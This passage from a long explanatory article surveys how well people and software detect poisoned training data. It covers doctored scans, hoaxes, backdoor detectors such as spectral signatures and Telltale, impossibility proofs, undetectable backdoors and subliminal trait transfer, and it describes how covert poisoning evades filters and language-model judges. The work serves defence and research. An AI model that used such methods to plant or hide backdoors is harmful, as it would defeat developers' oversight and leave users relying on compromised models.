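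On the untouched scans, the radiologists recognised cancer in 29 of 30 readings and raised no false alarms. But they also diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans where the software had added it, and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans where the software had removed it. When asked afterwards, one radiologist recalled some noise at the site of one removal, and none reported anything else unusual.

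Mirsky and colleagues then explained the attack and showed the radiologists 20 more scans. They still mistook added cancers for real ones in 60% or 70% of cases and missed removals in 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures for each). Crude fakes, in which the software pasted in a tumour from another patient, were easier to spot. One of the radiologists identified all ten, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

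Mirsky and colleagues conclude that adding more radiologists would probably not change the result, because the radiologists' diagnoses agreed closely, as did those of a cancer-screening program. By contrast, four reviewers who each catch half of the polluted items would together catch 94% if their mistakes were independent.

More recent fakes gave similar results. A March 2026 study in the journal *Radiology* tested 17 radiologists from six countries on real and machine-generated X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?*. Only 41% of them noticed any fakes when nobody had told them to expect any, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports. On a set of chest X-rays, half of them fake, individual radiologists told real from fake with 62% to 78% accuracy, and this did not rise with years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release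 *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that their diagnoses were about 92% accurate on real and fake images alike, so they could read a fake correctly without realising it was fake.

These results apply well to medical image datasets, because a radiologist who labels scans for training does much the same job as the three radiologists in Mirsky's study. That radiologist would label a doctored scan according to what the image shows, so the label would be wrong about the patient. The results apply less well to web text, where a reviewer can look up a doubtful claim.

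The closest test for text used Wikipedia hoaxes. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) paired 64 hoax articles with genuine ones of similar length and layout, and asked online raters to pick the hoax without searching the web. The raters were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If they recognised the hoax in some pairs and guessed in the rest, they recognised it in about a third, since 0.32 + 0.68 / 2 = 0.66. They tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoax was usually the longer article in the pair.

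These were hard cases, because each hoax had already got past Wikipedia's own checks and survived for at least a month. The checks themselves work better. Volunteers called patrollers look at 95% of new articles within a day, and they may search the web and inspect the author's record. Kumar and colleagues counted 12,901 hoaxes that patrollers flagged and 2,692 that they passed and other editors later exposed, which gives a sensitivity of 83%. This is an upper limit, because undiscovered hoaxes can't be counted. Kumar and colleagues found one themselves, about a supposed popcorn entrepreneur, that had lasted almost seven years.

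Patrollers thus miss a minority of the hoaxes that eventually come to light. But the best clues to a hoax, such as the author's editing history and whether other articles had already mentioned the subject, were outside its text. Someone reading a training set usually doesn't have this information.

Experience made a much larger difference when the task was to spot machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether a person or a language model had written each article. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing labeled 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written. They were close to guessing, but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used language models for writing flagged 93% of the machine-written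 articles and about 4% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, half of which were machine-written.

Such expertise can go out of date quickly, as it did for one of the five readers. This reader recognised at least 87% of the articles from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only five of 30 from OpenAI's o1-Pro, which came out during the study. The reader recognised none of the 30 that o1-Pro wrote under instructions meant to help it evade detection. The other four readers coped with the new model. All these models date from 2024, and later ones may not overuse the same words.

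Even near-perfect readers would be expensive. At $2 per text for each reader, having five people read ten million documents would cost $100 million. Individually, the study's readers wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 12% of the 150 human-written articles. Their majority vote flagged none, but with so few articles, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%, which would mean wrongly flagging up to about 200,000 of the ten million documents.

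Russell and colleagues also tested whether readers could recognize machine-written articles, not whether they could recognize false ones. A reader who can spot machine writing might have picked out the false vaccine articles that Alber and colleagues put into The Pile, because a language model wrote them. But that reader would also flag many accurate machine-written pages and miss false claims written by people.

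### Items with no visible fault

Attackers can pollute training data by altering an image and leaving its label correct, so that a picture of a dog is still labelled "dog" but teaches the model a false association. A reviewer who only compares pictures with labels will accept it. However, the examples in *Hide and Seek* were not well hidden from people who looked for alterations, and Liu and colleagues call the correctly labelled images they tested highly detectable.

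Text can be harder to review because a false sentence can look just like a true one. If a well-written chemistry page gave the wrong boiling point, a reviewer would have to look the number up to catch the error. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes planted training examples that resemble ordinary, on-topic questions and answers and contain nothing obviously harmful.

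Fact-checking doesn't help if every statement is true. Suppose that 10,000 people take a drug and 50 of them have a bad reaction. Someone who publishes accurate reports on all 50, and on only 50 of the other 9,950, produces 100 true documents in which half of the patients have a bad reaction, while the real rate is 0.5%. A model trained on them may learn that the drug is dangerous, although a fact-checker with unlimited time would approve every document.

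In the rule, s is zero for such items, so α is zero even if reviewers read the whole dataset. To notice the problem, someone has to compare documents with one another or with an outside figure for how often reactions occur. The birthday cakes posed the same difficulty by accident. Some data may also carry a trait that no reader could see even by comparing items.

### The missing measurement

No study appears to have measured what share of polluted items experts miss in a real training set. The claim that they miss most of them is inferred from how much of the data people can review and from laboratory tests of how well they detect pollution. For web-scale datasets, the limit on review is enough to support the claim, because people can read only a tiny fraction of the text. For a fine-tuning set that people can read in full, the claim depends on the kind of pollution. Reviewers would probably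 catch most visible patches but miss most realistic fakes.

The closest thing to a direct test is a pilot in *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), in which two of six machine-learning PhD students found the one planted sentence among 99 clean ones. The paper draws no conclusion from so small a trial. The polluted share was also a hundred times that of the running example, where reviewers meet a bad document once in 10,000, or about once every eight weeks of full-time reading. Reviewers who find one so rarely may well pay less attention.

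A developer could measure what share of polluted documents its reviewers catch by slipping known fakes into their reading, but this covers only the kinds of pollution the developer thought of. It could instead have two people read the same documents independently and estimate the total number of polluted documents from the overlap in what they find. If one finds 60 polluted documents, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the second reader has found half of the first reader's 60. If the second reader finds half of all polluted documents, there are about 100 in total, and the two have missed about 20. The estimate is too low if both readers tend to overlook the same documents, as the radiologists did.

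## How automated detectors work and what they miss

Software can check every item in a dataset, so its recall depends only on whether polluted items differ from clean ones on the features it measures. Most detectors are designed to find backdoors, and many look for traces that poisoned items leave in a model during training. Developers who use these detectors have to train a model on the suspect data before they can clean the data.

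### Groups inside the model

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before it produces an answer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, searched these representations for poisoned images. Suppose an attacker adds a coloured dot to photographs of planes and labels them "bird". The network learns that the dot means "bird", so the dot has a strong effect on the representation, and the planes end up some distance from the real birds. The method has five steps:

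1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poisoned items.
2. For each label, collect the representations R(x₁), …, R(xₙ) of the n items with that label and subtract their average, R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which the results vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are R(xᵢ) − R̄.
4. Give each item the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average in that direction.
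5. Remove the items with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest. The number to remove per label is 1.5 times the developer's upper estimate of how many items are poisoned.

The method relies on the gap between poisoned and clean items being the largest source of variation within a label. If a share ε of the items is poisoned and the averages of the two groups are a distance d apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between them. When ε is very small, ordinary differences between birds add more variance than this, and v points in another direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups almost completely if d² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. For ε = 5%, d must be about 11σ, and for ε = 0.01%, about 245σ. The method may also work with a smaller gap, but rare poison is harder to find because it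 adds less variance for the same d.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with 250 or 500 poisoned images in one class. The method usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst case they list, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network classified only 2% of triggered images as the attacker intended. One direction isn't always enough for other kinds of data, and *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) scores programs along ten directions.

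Activation clustering also works on one label at a time. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) assumes that the network gives poisoned and clean items the same label for different reasons. Among images labelled "bird", a real bird has wings and a beak, while a poisoned plane has the features of a plane plus the trigger. The method takes the values in the network's last hidden layer, compresses them to a few dimensions, and splits the items into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm. But as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means produces two groups whether or not the data contains poison, so the developer needs a further test to decide whether the split indicates poison.

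### Predictions and losses

Other detectors test how stable a prediction is. A program called STRIP repeatedly alters an image, for example by blending other pictures into it, and has the model classify each version. A picture of a dog soon stops looking like a dog, but a strong trigger may keep producing the attacker's answer, so the program flags images whose predictions hardly change. The method depends on the trigger surviving the alterations.

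Other detectors use the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from an item's label. The ABL detector flags items whose loss is lowest early in training, because a model often learns a trigger faster than it learns to recognise real objects. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, a paper by Gao, Peng and colleagues from the 2025 NDSS security conference, reports two exceptions. Items from Narcissus, an attack that adds faint noise to correctly labelled images, had a higher loss than clean items. Items from partial backdoors, in which the trigger works only on images of one class, often did too.

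Their own detector, Telltale, relies only on the assumption that the losses of poisoned and clean items fluctuate differently. It records each item's loss after every pass through the data and discards the losses from before training levels off. A small neural network compresses the rest, and a Fourier transform separates the result into slow and fast fluctuations. A clustering algorithm then flags items that lie outside the main group. In one test, Telltale without the Fourier transform found only 83% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 40% of the clean ones.

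*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) takes a more active approach, which requires a separate set of clean items (1,000 in their tests). It alternates between adjusting a model to reduce a loss on the clean set and adjusting it to increase that loss on the training data. The two adjustments roughly cancel out for clean training items, but poisoned items are affected mainly by the increase, so they end up with a high loss. If poison is rare, the increase acts almost entirely on clean items, so *ASSET* first picks out the most suspicious items in each batch and applies the increase only to those.

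### Telltale's figures in the running example

In their abstract, Gao and colleagues report that Telltale had a recall of at least 95.52% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.61% "in all our evaluations". Both figures come from the Narcissus test on CIFAR-10, in which 25 of 50,000 images (0.05%) were poisoned. Elsewhere the paper gives the recall for this test as 96%, which means Telltale found 24 of the 25 poisoned images. At a 0.61% false-positive rate, it also flagged about 305 clean images, so roughly 7% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

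The other tests included photographs, speech, film reviews and short questions, with pollution rates from 0.3% to 5%. Some results fell outside the limits given in the abstract. Telltale found 94.65% of the poisoned items in a set of spoken digits. It wrongly flagged 0.75% of clean images in ImageNet, 1.24% in an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10, and 1.97% in a test of an attack designed to make poisoned and clean items look alike inside the model.

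If the abstract's rates held for the running example of 10 million documents, 1,000 of them polluted, Telltale would find about 955 of the polluted ones and wrongly flag about 61,000 clean ones, a precision of about 1.5%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the rates at 0.01% pollution or on ordinary web text.

About 98 or 99 of every 100 flags would be wrong, but reviewers would have to read only 62,000 documents instead of 10 million. At two minutes each, that would take roughly one person-year instead of 167. If the reviewers recognised half of the polluted documents they read, they would confirm about 478 and leave 522 in the data, more than twice the 250 that implanted the gibberish backdoor. If the developer instead discarded everything flagged without reading it, only about 45 polluted documents would remain, fewer than the 100 that failed to implant the backdoor.

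Telltale would be hard to use on a large language model's main training data. Gao and colleagues trained their models for between 30 and 400 passes, which gave them a long record of losses for each item. Developers of large language models typically make only one pass or a few passes through most of their text, so they would have little or no loss curve to analyse.

Gao and colleagues confirmed that ASSET works well against Narcissus: ASSET found 91% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.46% of the clean ones. They criticise it for assuming that the data contains poison, and report that it flagged 37% of the images in the unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10. At that rate, it would flag 3.7 million documents in the running example. Against a partial backdoor, ASSET found only 73% of the poisoned images and again flagged more than a third of the clean ones.

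### Changing the attack

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET and seven earlier detectors against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows recall for three of the attacks and the average false-positive rate over all seven. Confusion training (CT) mixes in clean items with random labels to stop the model from learning real content, so the link between trigger and label stands out.

| Detector | Visible patch (5% poisoned) | Warped image (10%) | Narcissus (0.05%) | Average false positives |
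|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 95.6% | 0.6% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Activation clustering | 90.5% | 8.3% | 0% | 32.0% |
| STRIP | 25.4% | 5.1% | 0% | 6.4% |
| ABL (early loss) | 85.4% | 28.1% | 0% | 3.2% |
| CT | 99.0% | 95.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| ASSET | 99.5% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 1.5% |

Beatrix, the best of the seven earlier detectors tested against Narcissus, found only 12% of the poisoned images. Several detectors that found nearly all the visible patches missed nearly all the warped images, which the students in Liu and colleagues' study also tended to miss. Human reviewers and the spectral signatures detector can miss the same images, so a human would be a poor backup for that detector on warped images.

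Finding most of the poisoned images didn't always disable the backdoor. Spectral signatures found 95.6% of the 2,500 images with visible patches, but the 109 they missed were enough that a model trained on the remaining data still gave the attacker's answer for 48% of triggered images.

Most of these comparisons come from designers testing their own detector against others, and their own usually does best. *SCR* (2026) reports that its detector found at least 98% of poisoned images in every test, with average false-positive rates below 2%, while each earlier detector it tested failed against at least one attack on each dataset. Results that a rival team has reproduced are more convincing. Gao and colleagues also found that CT missed most Narcissus images (88%), and they measured ASSET's recall against Narcissus at 91%, close to the 92% its designers reported.

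Some missed items may also be harmless. Gao and colleagues examined the poisoned images that Telltale missed in two tests, 67 in one and 14 in the other. The backdoored model didn't give the attacker's answer for about 60% of them, so the researchers concluded that these images had no poisoning effect. But the model had learned the attacker's answer for the other 32.

### When poison is rare

For the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, the number of poisoned items matters more than their share of the data, so a detector for large datasets has to work at very low pollution rates. Pan and colleagues counted how many images with a visible patch each detector failed to remove from CIFAR-10 at different rates. Their counts, converted to recall, are as follows.

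| Detector | 0.05% (25 images) | 1% (500) | 5% (2,500) | 50% (25,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 93% | 96% | 68% |
| Activation clustering | 12% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| STRIP | 24% | 11% | 25% | 96% |
| ABL (early loss) | 72% | 94% | 85% | 92% |
| CT | 96% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| ASSET | 100% | 97% | 99% | almost 100% |

The change from 1% to 0.05% is the important one for web data, and there spectral signatures went from finding nearly all the poisoned images to finding none, which agrees with the formula above. This failure matters for Narcissus, which succeeded more than 99% of the time with 25 images. It may be harmless for simple patches, because 25 patched images may be too few to create a working backdoor, which would leave the detector no trace to find. Pan and colleagues found that the patch attack needed more than about 30 images to succeed more than 30% of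 the time.

Published detection rates can be misleading if the tests used far more poison than an attacker needs. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on code models succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) explains that the detection rates in its main tests look unusually low because it used much less poison than the original papers on the competing methods. The methods it tests judge whether a finished model has a backdoor and don't identify individual poisoned training items. *ConfGuard* (2025), whose detector looks for unusual confidence in a language model's output, also reports low recall when little of the training data was poisoned.

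### Without a clean reference set

Most recent detectors, including ASSET and CT, need some items that the developer knows to be clean, but spectral signatures, activation clustering and Telltale don't. Pan and colleagues' results for SPECTRE give a rough idea of how much clean items help. SPECTRE is a refinement of spectral signatures that uses clean items to make the poison stand out. Its average recall was 68%, compared with 52% for spectral signatures. Against an invisible trigger that differs from image to image, SPECTRE found 80% of the poison and spectral signatures found none. SPECTRE has other refinements too, so the clean items may not account for the whole difference.

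Clean items are easy to find when pollution is rare. In the running example, an unchecked random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 90% chance of containing no polluted ones. But 1,000 documents can't represent every language, subject and style in a web crawl. A detector whose reference set contains no Icelandic may flag an ordinary Icelandic page. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their clean images from CIFAR-10's test set, which has the same ten classes as the training data.

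### Language-model data

Most detectors in these comparisons were built for labelled images, but a language model's main training text has no labels. Pan and colleagues adapted five earlier detectors to unlabelled images, and each found less than 26% of the poison on average. Two of the three attacks barely worked, which left little to detect, but even against the third, the detectors found anywhere from 0.4% to 73% of the poison. Huang and colleagues found that detectors for labelled data can also fail on captioned images. The isolation ranking that led them to the birthday cakes works better on these, and can clean a dataset of millions of images in 15 minutes on four graphics processors.

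A developer can use a small language model to measure the perplexity of each text document, meaning how hard it is to predict, and discard the documents that score highest. This method assumes that polluted text is unusual, as random characters are, but a false statement can be fluent. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests such a filter on poisoned versions of benchmark questions, with a threshold that wrongly flags at most 5% of clean items. The filter found 2.8% of the poisoned items in a set of exam questions, and none where the trigger was a topic or meaning instead of a fixed string. It did worse than flagging 5% of items at random would have, because the poisoned questions were typically easier to predict than the clean ones.

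A filter that flagged items with a high loss also failed. In two of the three datasets, every poisoned item had a lower loss than every clean one, so flagging the lowest losses would have found them all. But a developer would have to know which end of the ranking to check, and the Narcissus images had high losses. On one of the measures that Huang and colleagues tested for ranking images, poisoned images tended to score high when they were rare but low when they made up 10% of the data. Checking both ends would add to the false alarms.

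A developer can also ask a language model to judge each item. This assumes that something in the item would look wrong to a careful reader. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) tests a 14-billion-parameter judge in a system where several participants share the answers used for training. For one attack, the judge missed almost 86% of the poisoned answers when it gave an immediate verdict, but only 3.75% when it reasoned step by step. Writing out that reasoning for billions of documents would take a lot of compute.

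Step-by-step reasoning can't help if the item contains no visible clue. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested word-frequency filters and language-model judges on fine-tuning data. Both found every item with an obvious trigger word. Against a covert attack meant to make a model favour a particular person, country or religion, they found only 0.1% to 5.8% of the poisoned items. The highest figure came from a judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. Without that information, the judge did worse than chance, flagging at most 1.2% of the poisoned items but 7.8% of the items in a clean dataset. The basic word filter did only slightly better than chance, flagging 4.1% to 5.1% of the poisoned items and 3.6% of the clean ones. Draganov and colleagues designed the attack but weren't promoting a detector, so these tests are more independent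 than most.

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE also failed to stop the attack. These failures are weaker evidence about rare pollution, because every item in the dataset was poisoned in the main tests, leaving no clean majority from which the poisoned items could stand out. Unlike the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, the attack also depended on the poisoned share of the data, so a few hundred poisoned items would probably have little effect in a huge dataset. The attack is a greater danger to a developer who obtains a whole fine-tuning set from one supplier.

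Detectors that use a language model's own training signals may do better. *GradSentry* (2026) calculates how each example would change the model's parameters and flags those whose effect is spread more evenly over many directions. It reports that this worked against several attacks and at several pollution rates, but its tests cover only fine-tuning. The calculation for each example also takes a lot of memory, and nobody has shown it is practical for the trillions of tokens in a main training set.

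### The cost of discarding every flagged item

If a detector has a low false-positive rate, a developer can discard the items it flags without a noticeable loss of overall accuracy. In Pan and colleagues' tests, models trained on the data left after ASSET's removals classified 94.6% of ordinary images correctly on average, compared with 94.1% for models trained on all the data. Activation clustering, by contrast, wrongly flagged 40% of the clean images in the test with visible patches, and accuracy fell from 93.4% to 76.9%. Even then, the backdoor still worked on 81% of triggered images.

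An average can hide the loss of rare data, because detectors' false alarms aren't random. Gao and colleagues found that the model misclassified about 59% of the 217 clean images that Telltale had flagged. Some may have had wrong labels, in which case removing them would help. Others were probably unusual examples that were hard for the model to learn, and these may be the only ones of their kind.

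Suppose the running example includes 5,000 documents in a small language and a detector flags 40% of them. The developer loses 2,000 documents, which is serious for that language, but the overall false-positive rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points and overall accuracy hardly changes. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, the word-frequency filter reacted to the formatting of computer code, so a developer who relied on it might discard legitimate programming examples.

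The spectral signatures method removes unusual items even from clean data. With an upper estimate of 250 poisoned images, the original procedure removes the 375 highest-scoring images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean, about 7% of the dataset. The method still found the poison when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class, so diversity alone didn't defeat it. But the class had equal numbers of each, and the test therefore doesn't show what would happen to a small group.

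SCR removes less clean data by first testing whether a class as a whole looks suspicious. On three unpoisoned image datasets, it found no suspicious classes and removed nothing. Web text doesn't come in labelled classes, so a developer would have to group the documents, perhaps by language or website. People could then read a sample of each group's flagged documents before discarding the rest, starting with the groups that would lose the largest share of their documents.

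## Whether complete detection is possible in principle

Complete detection means finding every polluted item while wrongly flagging few clean ones. The second condition is needed because a program that flags everything would also find all the pollution. None of the detectors tested so far meets both conditions for every kind of attack. A better one might, unless a mathematical obstacle prevents it. Several papers describe such obstacles, under different assumptions about what the attacker can do and how much the developer knows.

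### Planted and natural patterns

Suppose a bird club donates 300 photographs of herons to a training set, each with the club's small green logo in the corner. No other photograph in the set has the logo. The network learns to associate the logo with "heron", and may label a picture of a duck "heron" if someone pastes the logo onto it. Now suppose instead that an attacker added the logo to the same 300 photographs to create a backdoor. The files are identical in both cases, so a detector that receives only the files must give the same answer, and it will be wrong in one of them. More computing power wouldn't help, because the cases differ only in who added the logo and why.

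In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues make this argument about image datasets in general. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The resulting model was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. They also found that ImageNet contains a trigger nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model answer "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10, antlers do the same for "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

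Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector depends on some assumption about the clean data or the attack, even if its designers don't state it. They sort existing defences by assumption and describe one way each can fail.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned items form a separate group inside the model | The attacker knows about the defence and avoids leaving such a group |
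| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | The trigger is a large but ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned items don't help the model with clean ones | The poisoned items have correct labels |
| Every feature the model needs appears in more items than an attacker can plant | Some important features appear in only a few items |

Khaddaj and colleagues built their own detector on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average score on items with a certain feature when the training set contains k such items. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more. A working backdoor must raise the score from low to high as the planted items accumulate, so its strength must be large at some k. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for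 a defence to prefer removing the weaker one.

The assumption held in seven of the eight tests on CIFAR-10. In the eighth, 5% of the images were poisoned, and half of those were enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding another poisoned image had no effect. Estimating the strengths from smaller samples of the data solved the problem. The method required training 100,000 models for each test, which rules it out for large language models.

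This approach avoids the question of intent. The developer in the heron example has good reason to remove the logo no matter who added it, because the model has the same weakness either way. But the model needs many of the strong features. Antlers are good evidence of a deer, so a detector that removed every image with antlers would make the model worse at recognising deer.

### A proof about detectors in general

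*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether all N training items come from a clean distribution, P₀, or a share of them comes from another distribution, P_b. The detector must say which happened. This is easier than listing the polluted items, since anyone with a correct list would know whether the data was polluted.

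One impossibility proof rules out poison that is almost the same as clean data by requiring a total variation distance of at least 1 − β between the clean and poisoned distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no items in common. The proof shows that if the number of possible items is infinite and β is above zero, every detector does no better than guessing on some pair of distributions, even if it has the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly.

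An example shows why that knowledge isn't enough. Suppose clean documents are drawn evenly from an enormous pool, while the attacker draws only from a small, secret part of it. Any document the attacker adds could also have appeared in clean data, so the only clue is that some documents repeat too often. As with shared birthdays in a class, repeats become likely only once the number of draws approaches the square root of the number of possibilities. Detection therefore requires a dataset of roughly √(β|X|) items, where |X| is the number of possible items. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7,398 different images, so the required dataset size is a number with more than 3,600 digits.

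The proof rules out a single detector that works against every conceivable attack, including attacks that would do nothing to a model. Unlike the attacker's documents in this example, real poison has to teach the model something, and 250 documents that all teach the same response to the same phrase have much more in common than random draws from a pool. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

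Warren (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, tries to derive a guarantee of detection from the requirement that an attack must work, without assuming a particular kind of attack. The task is to decide whether someone has poisoned a data source that was once clean. A developer with an old, trusted copy of a dataset may be in that position, but a general crawl of the web has no known clean period.

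### Learning from the items already found

A developer who has confirmed some polluted items could try to train a classifier to recognise the rest. Goel and colleagues point out that this may be impossible, depending on how many items are known, how many dimensions the data has, and how complicated a rule is needed to separate polluted items from clean ones. Their example is 500 known items in 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image.

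A rule can fit the known items perfectly and still be wrong. A simple classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 values by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. It has 3,073 adjustable numbers, enough to split almost any 500 images into two groups in any way. If it separates 250 polluted images from 250 clean ones, it may therefore be using an accidental difference, such as slightly darker skies. A developer may also have fewer images to work with. Goel and colleagues' main poisoning tests on CIFAR-10 used 500 poisoned images in total, so a developer with a discovery share of 0.1 would have only 50.

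The number of dimensions matters less if the developer knows what kind of rule to look for. The trigger in those tests turned 0.3% of the pixels white, about three out of 1,024, and there are about 178 million ways to choose three pixels. If any given pixel is white in at most a tenth of ordinary images, each known poisoned image rules out at least nine-tenths of the remaining wrong choices on average, and about ten images would identify the right one. But the developer must first assume that the trigger is three white pixels, and Khaddaj and colleagues say no detector can avoid assumptions of this kind.

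Kaneko (2026) proves a more hopeful result for the developer in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The paper considers triggers defined by a rule, such as a writing style, so that blocking one example doesn't block the others. If the attacker conveys the rule only through the labels of the poisoned items, the model has to learn it from those examples. A developer with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and obtain a model that recognises the triggers. The attacker therefore can't teach a rule that is too hard for the developer to learn this way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the developer's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn and both failed when it was hard.

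In the running example, 250 documents would have been enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. By Kaneko's reasoning, finding 250 of the poisoned documents, a discovery share of 0.25, should be enough to reconstruct the backdoor's rule, whereas deletion requires a share of 0.9. The proof offers no guarantee with only the 89 documents confirmed in the earlier example. It also doesn't cover poisoned items whose content the attacker has adjusted to suit the rule, or help a developer who has no examples to start from.

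### A dishonest trainer

Papers on data poisoning often cite a stronger result from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a mechanism in the model that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application, such as by changing the last digits of the amount requested.

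One version uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless an application carries a valid signature. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original. A bank that can only submit applications and look at the answers therefore cannot feasibly detect the backdoor.

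Another version escapes detection even by a bank that can inspect everything, including the parameters and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think. The company uses the right data and training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from.

The training data in this construction is clean, so it can't show that polluted data is undetectable. The construction also depends on control of the developer's random numbers, which someone who plants documents on the web doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, citing the spectral signatures of Tran and colleagues, but that method has since completely missed several kinds of poison, so the suggestion is weak evidence too. Their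 proof does matter to a developer who starts from somebody else's model, because checking or deleting training data can't remove a backdoor that didn't come from that data.

### Traits hidden in ordinary-looking data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one language model to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated their procedure:

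1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on those answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

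The student was Qwen2.5-7B, a public model from Alibaba. When the animal was wolves and both training and testing used the model's standard opening instruction, the student named wolves in up to 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. The share reached 97.9% when the opening instruction called the model ChatGPT at both stages. The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model's parameters. With a very small adapter and the standard instruction, the share was 1%. Changing or removing the standard instruction before the questions reduced the 50.4% to between 13% and 20%. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all, and training all the parameters instead of an adapter eliminated the effect.

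Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute that an adapter is necessary, since they found transfer when they trained all the parameters. Their model was much smaller, with 160 million parameters. They also tested how similar the teacher and student have to be. For each pair, they counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had learned from a teacher without the preference. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among the students counted.

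| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, though *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. Without one, the effect is usually small.

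A short calculation shows why a shared base helps. Suppose both models start from parameters θ₀ and fine-tuning has moved the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. Training the student for one small step to match the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of that change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. Whatever the text is about, the step doesn't move the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, so the calculation doesn't apply.

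The numbers contain nothing that a person or program could find by reading them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues showed language models couldn't work out the animal from the data. In Hu and colleagues' own test, GPT-5.4-mini proposed explanations over many rounds, with feedback on how well each fitted, and never named the animal in 20 runs.

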